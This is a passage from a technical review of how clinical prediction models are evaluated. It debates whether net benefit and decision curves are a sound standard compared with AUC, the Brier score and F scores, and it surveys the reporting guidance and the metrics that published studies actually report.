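The remaining disagreement is about whether to summarise performance across the range of thresholds as one number. Software that chooses among hundreds of candidate models needs a single number, and a bounded or weighted Brier score is better than the ordinary score if the range is right. For a choice between two finished models, a plot takes almost no effort to make and shows whether their curves cross. The software that Flores and colleagues provide for their bounded scores can also draw this plot.

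## Whether net benefit is a sound standard

Critics of AUC and the Brier score rely heavily on examples in which the test that scores better on these metrics has a lower net benefit. Those examples count against the metrics only if net benefit is a good guide to what helps patients, and statisticians have raised several objections to net benefit.

### Who chooses the threshold

Net benefit depends on a ratio of harms that someone has to choose, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Vickers and colleagues reply that researchers need only a plausible range, which they can get by asking doctors about ordinary practice. Their urologist, who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, arrived at a risk range of 5% to 20% partly by considering colleagues and patients. Some colleagues would biopsy men at a risk of 6% or 7%. About 5% of 70-year-olds have high-grade cancer,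 and urologists don't routinely biopsy men of that age. Some older men, and men who dislike medical procedures, might not agree to a biopsy until their risk reached about 15%.

Vickers and colleagues think that patients should help decide about their own care but needn't help set the range of threshold probabilities for a study, because the range already allows for differences in their preferences. This reasoning holds only if doctors know what their patients would accept. Surveys can check whether they do. In one survey, women accepted 500 false-positive mammograms for each extra cancer found.

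Sometimes an official body has set the risk threshold. NG12, the guideline on suspected cancer for general practitioners in England, is intended to have patients referred if their risk of cancer is at least 3%. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* (2025) applies that threshold to a new blood test, so one missed cancer counts as much as 32 unnecessary referrals. Official figures can conflict. For tamoxifen, a drug that helps to prevent breast cancer, Flores and colleagues found a historical threshold of 1.66%, a commonly cited one of 2% and a current US recommendation of 3%. These imply that a missed cancer is 59, 49 or 32 times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

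Disagreement about the threshold matters only if the best strategy changes within the range of thresholds considered. The prostate marker in the 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy for every three cancers it misses, so it helps only people with a threshold above about 11%. A patient with a 15% threshold should use it, but the urologist with a 10% threshold should not. Following the 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues, an analyst would typically conclude in such cases that the marker is of unproven benefit, or useful only to people with certain preferences. This may disappoint a hospital that wants a yes or no, but a single AUC would not have resolved the disagreement either.

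If doctors can't name any threshold, Vickers and colleagues consider the question moot, since nobody can act on a predicted risk without some idea of what counts as high. Users therefore need a threshold, but the one they name may not reflect real harms. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold isn't based on the harms and benefits of a specific action.

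Some researchers skip this step. *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model* (2025), on patients with ulcerative colitis, reports clinical utility at thresholds from 6% to 90%. A threshold of 90% implies that intervening needlessly is nine times as bad as missing a patient at nutritional risk. *Survival analysis using machine learning in transplantation* (2025), a tutorial, suggests that the threshold at which net benefit peaks can be considered optimal. But a calibrated model's net benefit can only fall or stay level as the threshold rises, because false positives are weighted more heavily. The peak is therefore at a threshold of zero, and following the advice would mean treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues call choosing a threshold from the curve a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding".

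### Whether treating a true case is worth the same to everyone

A threshold gives the ratio of the harm of unnecessary treatment to the harm of a missed case, but not the size of either. A patient for whom both harms are trivial can have the same 10% threshold as one for whom both are grave. This is a problem when analysts average net benefit over thresholds, because the average gives every true positive the same value.

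Flores and colleagues object that net benefit gives treating a true case the same value for every patient, which is often wrong. Men with prostate cancer may agree about the value of survival but differ about living with the side effects of treatment. Suppose untreated cancer is a loss of 1 for everyone, and the burden of treatment is a loss of 0.05 for one man and 0.20 for another. Their risk thresholds for treatment are then 5% and 20%, and treating a true case is worth 0.95 to the first man and 0.80 to the second. Net benefit counts both as 1, so Flores and colleagues prefer to average losses.

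*The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader problem that also affects averages of losses. Patients' thresholds may differ because a drug works better for some than for others, while the harm of unnecessary treatment may be the same for all of them.

The choice of assumption can determine which model is better. Suppose half the patients have a threshold of 10% and half have 20%, and a hospital must choose between the rule-in and rule-out models from earlier sections. The table shows the rule-out model's advantage per 1,000 patients, in units of whichever quantity is assumed to be the same for all patients.

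| What is the same for every patient | Advantage at 10% | Advantage at 20% | Better model on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of treating a true case (average net benefit) | +9.8 | −18.0 | Rule-in |
| Harm of untreated disease (average loss) | +8.8 | −14.4 | Rule-in |
| Harm of unnecessary treatment | +88 | −72 | Rule-out |

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues give a starker example of two groups of patients with thresholds of 10% and 11%. Treatment makes little difference to the first group but is a matter of life and death for the second. Giving the groups equal weight would make no sense, even though their thresholds are similar.

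Their remedy is to weight each threshold by how much is at stake and how many patients have it. For example, if a lifestyle programme is half as effective as statins at preventing heart attacks and strokes, its net benefit counts half as much in the total. This requires estimates of the size of benefits and harms, which net benefit was designed to avoid. The weighting also made little difference in their own test, which compared four ways of predicting cardiovascular disease and considered lifestyle advice for people below 10% risk. The best model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people with the chosen weights and 8.5 with a simple average of net benefit from 5% to 10%, and the ranking stayed the same. The weights matter more when decision curves cross, as those of the rule-in and rule-out models do.

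Comparing models separately at each threshold requires none of these assumptions, as Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues accept. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, similarly conclude that adding up or comparing net benefit or expected loss from different thresholds requires further assumptions. The objection is therefore a good reason not to summarise a decision curve as one number, but it does not justify distrusting the curve itself.

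### Whether the argument is circular

Assel and colleagues admit that clinical judgement is built into net benefit. Its success in their scenarios is therefore not independent evidence that it is a sound standard, because anyone who enters a ratio of 19 to 1 will get a ranking that reflects that ratio.

However, judgement sets only the ratio used to weigh false positives against true positives. The numbers of each come from patients, so the ratio alone does not determine the result. At a 10% threshold, either of Nam and colleagues' two prostate cancer calculators could have had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man, but neither did.

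A better argument for net benefit is its derivation. Anyone who accepts the ratio of harms, and agrees that harms to different patients can be added up, should prefer the model with the lower total harm, which is also the one with the higher net benefit. Testing whether the ratio is right requires evidence other than the doctor's stated threshold, such as a study of how biopsies and delayed diagnoses affect length and quality of life. If such a study put the threshold at 3%, ranking models by net benefit at 10% would still match the urologist's intuitions but might put the wrong model first.

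### Confidence intervals and the value of more data

Researchers estimate net benefit from a sample, so chance affects the estimate. *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief* (2026) describes a model for organophosphate poisoning validated on 42 patients. At a 10% threshold, the model's net benefit was 0.254 (95% confidence interval 0.127 to 0.384), compared with 0.233 for treating everyone. The paper equates the difference of 0.021 with 19 fewer unnecessary interventions per 100 patients. But missing one more patient would have lowered the model's net benefit by 1/42, or about 0.024, making it worse than treating everyone.

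The interval of 0.127 to 0.384 is not much help in comparing the two strategies, because both net benefits fall when a sample happens to include few patients with the outcome and rise when it includes many. The relevant interval is the one for the difference between the two net benefits.

Statisticians disagree about whether to report uncertainty intervals for net benefit. Hoessly recommends showing uncertainty, and others argue that policymakers need some measure of it, especially when current practice is to treat no one. Vickers and colleagues reply that statistical significance is irrelevant to the decision, because a doctor with a patient in the clinic has to choose, just as a person going home has to take one of two buses. If one bus takes 30 minutes on average and the other takes 35, a person in a hurry should take the faster one even if the difference isn't significant.

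Supporters of this view add that requiring statistical significance would make much research infeasible. They imagine a validation study of 600 men, 25% of whom have high-grade cancer, and a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.76. At a 10% threshold, the model's net benefit is 0.167, compared with 0.157 for biopsying everyone, which is equivalent to 9 fewer biopsies per 100 men. The difference is not significant (p = 0.058). To have a reasonable chance of a significant result, a study would need four or five times as many men at a 10% threshold and about 12,000 at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would be too few. But this is because the two strategies have almost the same net benefit at that threshold, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

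Their alternative is to ask how much good further research would do. Perfect information would help only if it showed that doctors had chosen the wrong strategy. Its expected value is

average of the highest net benefit − highest average net benefit,

where both averages are over the plausible true values. The first term is what doctors would achieve if they always knew the best strategy, and the second is what they achieve by choosing now.

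Suppose that in the example the uncertainty about the difference at a 10% threshold follows a bell curve. The model then has about a 97% chance of being better than biopsying everyone, and the expected value of perfect information is about 0.00006 per man, or 6 true positives per 100,000 men. At a 7.5% threshold, where the evidence hardly favours either strategy, it is roughly 100 per 100,000. More data would therefore be much more valuable for men with the lower threshold, though whether a study is worth its cost also depends on how many men face the decision.

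Researchers seldom use this method for prediction models because it is fairly complex. A simpler option is to report the probability that the model is the best strategy. A value just above 50% would mean that doctors should use the model for now while researchers collect more data.

The argument about the buses is right for someone who has to choose and can switch at no cost. But a hospital that adopts a model may have to pay for software and training, and an advantage that could easily be due to chance may not justify the expense. Vickers and colleagues also accept that statistical significance may help decide which options are reasonable. On that view, a reader could decline to consider a model tested on 42 patients without violating decision theory.

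### How large a difference is worth having

In theory any increase in net benefit is worthwhile, but a test takes time and money and may do harm. The test tradeoff, which is 1 divided by the increase in net benefit, is the number of patients who must have the test for each extra true positive, after allowing for false positives.

At a 5% threshold, test A, the sensitive lymph node test, has a higher net benefit than operating on everyone, by 0.1689 − 0.1579 = 0.0110. The test tradeoff is 1/0.0110, or about 91 patients. At a 10% threshold, the difference is 0.0344 and the tradeoff falls to 29.

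Investigators can also include the burden of the test in the decision curve. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many tests a doctor would do to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 magnetic resonance scans, each scan has a "test harm" of 1/30, or 0.033, which the analyst subtracts from net benefit at every threshold. If test A were such a scan, its net benefit at a 5% threshold would fall to 0.136, and surgeons would do better to operate on everyone. At 10% it would fall to 0.112, just above the 0.111 for operating on everyone.

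Differences in net benefit can also be deceptively small. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery for every woman. But ADNEX spares 296 of the 894 women an unnecessary operation and misses 20 cancers, which at this threshold count as much as 180 unnecessary operations. The net gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations, or 13 per 100 women.

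Rousson and Zumbrunn call this second way of counting the net benefit for the untreated. It is

TN − FN × (1 − c)/c,

where TN is the share of all patients who are true negatives. The difference between two models on this scale is always (1 − c)/c times their difference in ordinary net benefit, so the better model is the same. Rousson and Zumbrunn worry that the choice of scale will still influence readers. They compare a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity to one with 99%, when half of all patients have the disease. At a 10% threshold, the better test adds the equivalent of 5 true positives per 100 patients on the ordinary scale, or 45 unnecessary treatments avoided on the other.

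Rousson and Zumbrunn propose adding the net benefit for treated patients to the net benefit for untreated patients. This "overall net benefit" has a maximum of 1 and does not change if the analyst swaps the labels "diseased" and "healthy". But it gives a treated case the same weight as an avoided treatment, although at a 10% threshold a treated case is worth nine avoided treatments. They concede that the total may be difficult to interpret. A more practical solution, from Vickers and colleagues, is to report interventions avoided when current practice is to treat everyone.

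### Case-control studies

The artificial prevalence in a case-control study can reverse a comparison based on net benefit. Suppose researchers had tried test A on 500 patients with spread and 500 without. If they took 50% as the prevalence, the net benefit at a 5% threshold would be 0.462 for the test and 0.474 for operating on everyone, so they would reject the test. At the true prevalence of 20%, the test is better, with a net benefit of 0.169 compared with 0.158 for operating on everyone.

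Rousson and Zumbrunn correct for this by combining the true prevalence, π₀, with the study's sensitivity and specificity. The predicted risks also need correcting if the model was fitted to the study's patients. If p is a predicted risk and π is the prevalence in the study, the corrected risk p₀ is given by

p₀/(1 − p₀) = p/(1 − p) × [π₀/(1 − π₀)] × [(1 − π)/π].

If the study prevalence is 50% but the true prevalence is 20%, a predicted risk of 50% becomes 20% after adjustment for the difference. If the true prevalence is uncertain, researchers can draw a decision curve for each plausible value.

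### What a high net benefit leaves open

Net benefit is not strictly proper, so predicted probabilities can differ from the true ones without reducing it, although Assel and colleagues say that any difference does. For example, a model can have the highest possible net benefit at a 10% threshold while greatly exaggerating the risk of patients above that threshold, which could frighten them into accepting a much more drastic treatment.

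Checking a range of thresholds reduces this problem. To have the highest expected net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 20%, a model must predict the correct risk for every patient whose true risk is within that range. For other patients, it only has to predict a risk on the correct side of the range.

Two models can also have the same net benefit but make different errors, as Hoessly points out. Tests A and B have the same net benefit at a 20% threshold, but among 1,000 patients, test A leads to 590 lymph node dissections and misses 10 cases, while test B leads to 140 dissections and misses 100. The difference in dissections would matter to a hospital with few surgeons.

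A low net benefit does not show whether a model ranks patients badly or merely gives the wrong risks. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could achieve at each threshold if doctors used the best cut-off. A large gap between the curves means recalibration would help.

Decision curves also provide no evidence that treatment works. The effect of treatment enters the calculation only through the threshold. If doctors set a 10% threshold because they believe a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, the model's decision curve will look the same even if the drug prevents none. Existing treatment can distort the results too. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues define a true positive as someone who receives statins and would have had a heart attack or stroke without them. If many high-risk people in the validation data were already taking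 statins, some will have avoided the event because of the drug, and the analysis will count them as false positives.

Finally, net benefit is calculated as if doctors and patients always follow the threshold. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that an anxious doctor might recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. If surgeons using test A also operated on every patient with a negative result, the test's net benefit at a 5% threshold would fall from 0.169 to 0.158, the same as operating on everyone without testing. Researchers can find out what doctors do in practice only through impact studies, which measure how a model changes decisions and patients' outcomes.

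## What guidance recommends and what researchers report

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting both AUC and net benefit in the review where they test ADNEX, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2025). They wrote it for STRATOS, an international initiative that advises researchers on statistical methods. Andrew Vickers, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the main paper against the Brier score. Most published studies report AUC but leave out net benefit, and many leave out calibration too.

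### Two criteria and 32 measures

Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures: 3 of discrimination, 6 of calibration, 9 of overall performance (including the Brier score), 11 of classification at a threshold, and 3 of clinical utility. They argue that a measure should be proper and should have a clear focus, either describing the predictions statistically or evaluating decisions by weighing the harms of errors appropriately.

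Seventeen measures meet both criteria, including AUC, the Brier score, net benefit and all six measures of calibration. Another 14 meet only one, and 12 of these are improper, such as accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly. Suppose every patient in a group has a true risk of 20%, and doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. If the model predicts 20%, doctors treat everyone and accuracy is 20%. If it wrongly predicts 5%, they treat no one and accuracy is 80%.

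Partial AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve are proper but do not meet the focus criterion, because they weight errors unequally without reference to harm. Only the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fails both criteria.

The second criterion leaves more room for judgement than the first. The Brier score averages decision losses over all thresholds, so it arguably also mixes statistics with decisions. Van Calster and colleagues class it as purely statistical, which is fair if nobody uses it to decide whether to adopt a model.

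They call four items essential:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition

For ADNEX, the last of these plots shows that most women with benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while those of women with cancer were much more spread out.

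### Why AUC is on the list and the Brier score is not

The two criteria can't explain this choice, since both measures meet them and only the Brier score is strictly proper. Van Calster and colleagues don't dispute the score's validity, but they prefer to assess discrimination and calibration separately because poor discrimination and poor calibration call for different remedies.

ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.133, which could reflect poor ranking of women by risk or miscalibrated risk estimates. Its AUC of 0.91 and its ratio of observed to expected cancers of 1.23 show that it ranked women well but underestimated their risks. Van Calster and colleagues also find Brier score values hard to interpret.

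They do consider the Brier score useful for comparing models on the same data, though such comparisons weren't the main subject of their review. A developer could therefore use it to choose among candidate models without going against their advice. Including AUC doesn't contradict what Vickers has written elsewhere either, because the review recommends it only as a measure of discrimination.

### What recalibration did to ADNEX

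Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the ADNEX risks by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of each predicted risk. This changes the risks but not their order.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed cancers divided by expected cancers | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity at 10% | 64% | 42% |
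| Accuracy at 10% | 79% | 69% |
| F1 score at 10% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

All the strictly proper measures improved. This was to be expected, because Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 894 women, and a ratio of 1.00 was certain for the same reason. The more interesting result is that accuracy and F1 got worse although the risks were now closer to the truth. Someone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the miscalibrated one. (Improper measures don't always mislead. The average absolute error of the predictions improved slightly.)

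The percentages imply that 118 more women had a predicted risk of at least 10% after the correction. Thirteen of them had cancer and 105 did not, so the correction removed 13 errors and added 105, which lowers accuracy. But a 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as being as bad as nine unnecessary operations, so finding 13 more cancers justifies up to 117 unnecessary operations. The correction added 105, so it helps by a small margin.

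The margin is small because 11% of those 118 women had cancer, close to the 10% risk at which surgeons using this threshold would be indifferent between operating and not. ADNEX had underestimated these women's risks, but whether they had surgery made little difference to total harm. Net benefit at 10% therefore barely reflected the miscalibration, which is obvious from the calibration plot. A woman who wanted to know her own risk would still have been better off with the corrected figure, which is a good argument for reporting both net benefit and calibration.

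Van Calster and colleagues also found that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either default strategy at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians had named. This is stronger support for using the model than the result at 10% alone.

### The same charge against the F score

Researchers in machine learning often summarise a classifier by its F score, and medical researchers have started to do the same. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found fewer than 100 papers from 2013 that mentioned it in PubMed, a database of medical research, and nearly 3,000 from 2023. With TP, FP and FN as shares of all patients, the score is

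F = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP].

A larger β gives more weight to sensitivity. Almost everyone sets β to 1, which gives the F1 score. A PubMed search for "F1 score" returned 13,531 records, compared with 88 for "F2 score".

Assel and Vickers use the same approach as in the earlier paper on the Brier score. They imagine a cancer with a prevalence of 20%, for which most clinicians would do a biopsy at a risk of 5% to 10%, and compare four tests. Their "highly sensitive" test has the same sensitivity and specificity as test A, the sensitive lymph node test.

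| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.1158 | 0.1111 |
| Sensitive test | 90% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.1632 | 0.1444 |
| Highly sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 |
| Extremely sensitive test | 99% | 47% | 0.48 | 0.1757 | 0.1509 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 |

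The specific test has the highest F1 but misses 40% of cancers. At a 5% threshold, choosing it over the extremely sensitive test would lose the equivalent of 60 true positives per 1,000 patients, and biopsying everyone would be better than using the specific test.

The formula shows why. Since FN = π − TP, a test with an F1 score of f satisfies

(2 − f)TP = f(π + FP).

One more true positive therefore offsets (2 − f)/f more false positives, the same trade-off that net benefit uses at a threshold of f/2. The implied threshold is 30% for the specific test, which has an F1 of 0.60, and 24% for the highly sensitive test. Both are far above the 5% to 10% that clinicians wanted. The implied threshold also depends on how well the test performs, much as Hand argues that the weights behind AUC depend on the model.

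For any β, the implied threshold is f/(1 + β²), so a larger β lowers it. With β = 3, the F score ranks all four tests correctly at 20% prevalence. Assel and Vickers reply that no β works reliably, because at 12.5% prevalence and a 10% threshold, F3 is still higher for the extremely sensitive test, while net benefit is higher for the sensitive one. But the two net benefits are 0.0722 and 0.0736, a difference of only about one true positive per 1,000 patients, so their case against F1 is much stronger than their case against all F scores. Still, an analyst who can name a threshold has no reason to look for a β that approximates it.

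### What the TRIPOD+AI checklist requires

Many medical journals expect studies of prediction models to follow a reporting guideline called TRIPOD. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated it to cover machine learning as well as regression. Several of the 27 main items in the new checklist concern performance. Researchers should specify every measure and plot they used, such as those for discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, and explain why they used them. If a model sorts patients into categories, they should explain how they chose the thresholds. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.

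TRIPOD+AI gives decision curve analysis as an example of how to assess clinical utility, and Assel and Vickers cite it as recommending net benefit. However, Collins and colleagues state that the checklist "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model", so a study that reported only AUC, and gave a reason, could arguably comply.

The two sets of guidance also differ on confidence intervals, even though several people, including Collins and Van Calster, worked on both. TRIPOD+AI recommends them without exempting any measure. The STRATOS review makes an exception for clinical utility, arguing that confidence intervals conflict with the principles of decision analysis, though it reports one for the net benefit of ADNEX.

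### What machine learning papers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a conference on fairness and accountability (FAccT), and a smaller one on machine learning in health (CHIL). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find the papers that tested a binary classifier (one that sorts cases into two classes) and to record the metrics those papers used.

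Accuracy was the most common metric at the two general conferences, ICML (55.8% of relevant papers) and FAccT (61.3%). At the health conference, 78.8% of relevant papers reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. The area under the precision–recall curve appeared in 27.7% of the health papers, 8.7% of those at ICML and 2.9% of those at FAccT. Flores and colleagues report that fewer than 15% of papers used strictly proper scores such as the Brier score or log loss, and fewer than 5% did at ICML.

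The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably about right, since Flores and colleagues checked a few papers by hand and found the model reliable on these metrics. The figures for the Brier score are more doubtful, because the researchers told the model to look for Brier scores and net benefit but left both off the list of metric names it could use in its summary. It may therefore have missed some papers that reported them.

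Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers often choose metrics that don't suit the decisions their models would support. Results from a stronger language model suggested that most of these decisions concerned one case at a time, with no fixed number of places to fill. But they left this result out of their summary because classifying the decisions took more complex reasoning. The survey is therefore better evidence of which metrics researchers report than of whether those choices are wrong.

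### What medical papers report

In *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, Whittle, Legha and colleagues (2026) counted by hand the metrics used in 287 cancer prediction studies published in June and July 2023. Of these studies, 89 tested a model on data not used to develop it. Of those 89, 64% assessed calibration and 37% assessed clinical utility.

Reviews in other fields give very different figures. The table also draws on *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* (2025), *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* (2025), *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* (2026), and *The predictive value of machine learning for the response to anti-TNF-α therapy* (2026).

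| Subject | Number reviewed | Assessed calibration | Assessed clinical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, tests on new data | 89 studies | 64% | 37% |
| Death in people with kidney failure | 50 studies | 48% | 2% |
| Outcomes after diabetes in pregnancy | 115 models | 26% | 9% |
| Sarcopenia (loss of muscle) | 28 studies | 36% | 21% |
| Drug response in Crohn's disease | 29 studies | 69% | 55% |

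Researchers report discrimination much more often, in 82% of the kidney failure studies and for 94% of the models in the pregnancy review. Only 4% of the kidney failure studies gave a Brier score. The differences between rows may reflect the age of the studies as well as habits in each field, so they don't show whether reporting is improving.

The missing calibration results matter because models with similar AUCs can differ greatly in calibration. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026) compared several methods of predicting deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Random forests and support vector machines, two popular machine learning methods, ranked patients about as well as the others but were poorly calibrated. A Brier score would not have fully made up for the missing results. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence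 in AI-based ASCVD prediction* (2026), an audit of models for cardiovascular disease, did not count a Brier score alone as evidence of calibration.

Studies that do assess calibration or net benefit often do it badly. In the pregnancy review, nine of the 30 models with calibration results relied on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Van Calster and colleagues call this test outdated because it can miss poor calibration in a small study and flag a trivial error in a very large one. The decision curve in one Crohn's disease study covered thresholds from 5% to 95%, although the reasonable range for changing a patient's drug was 10% to 50%, according to the review. Researchers printed a ROC curve for 69 of the 115 pregnancy models but marked the cut-offs on only 11 of the curves. Without cut-offs, a doctor can't tell which point on the curve corresponds to a given risk.

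Reporting guidelines have not yet solved the problem. Only 12% of the studies in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) mentioned following TRIPOD, although 79% were published after its first version. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) found that machine learning studies met 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average, while studies using conventional statistics met 38% of the items in the older TRIPOD checklist. This comparison is a little unfair to machine learning, because the checklists differ and TRIPOD+AI probably appeared after many of these studies.

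### How often the metrics disagree

Leaving out AUC, the Brier score or net benefit would do little harm if all three nearly always favoured the same model. There seems to be no study of how often they disagree across many real models, and individual comparisons have had mixed results. AUC and net benefit favoured the same one of the two prostate cancer calculators that Nam and colleagues tested. But in the breast cancer comparison by Flores and colleagues, the model with the worst ordinary Brier score did best over the thresholds that doctors debate.

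In *Is the new model better?*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared two models that predict early loss of ovarian function in female survivors of childhood cancer. One uses the radiation dose prescribed to the abdomen and pelvis, which is in the medical records. The other uses an estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries, which takes more work to obtain. They tested both on 875 survivors, 50 of whom had the condition.

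| Measure | Prescribed dose | Ovarian dose |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Scaled Brier score (higher is better) | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Precision–recall area | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Survivors with a predicted risk of 50% or more | 13 | 37 |
| Of these, number with the condition | 6 | 30 |

The extra work of estimating the ovarian dose is pointless if judged by AUC but clearly worthwhile if judged by the Brier score. The last two rows give the net benefit at a 50% threshold, where one false positive cancels one true positive. It is (30 − 7)/875, or 0.026, for the ovarian-dose model and (6 − 7)/875, or −0.001, for the other model. A doctor who would act only at such a high risk should therefore use the ovarian-dose model, which is also the better model by the Brier score. These counts don't show which model is better for a doctor who would act at a risk of 5%. With only 50 cases, the small difference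 in AUC could easily be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also compared imperfect models numerically in a range of hypothetical scenarios. When the condition was rare, changes in AUC and in the scaled Brier score were negatively correlated, so a new model that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. They describe conflicts between metrics as "not uncommon", but how often conflicts occurred in their comparison depends on the scenarios they chose.

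However, a disagreement between metrics may make little difference to patients. If two models have nearly the same net benefit at the relevant thresholds, choosing between them by AUC or the Brier score can't do much harm. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compared several methods on the same data sets and found only modest differences in clinical utility, with no method consistently best. The exception was a data set on heart disease, where the best two methods reached a net benefit of about 0.020 and the others had lower net benefit.

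Published examples can't show how common serious conflicts are, because researchers often choose the examples to illustrate a flaw in some metric. The frequency is also hard to work out from ordinary studies. Of the 50 kidney failure studies, two reported a Brier score, one reported a decision curve, and none reported both. A proper count would require individual patients' predictions and outcomes for many models, and researchers seldom share those data.
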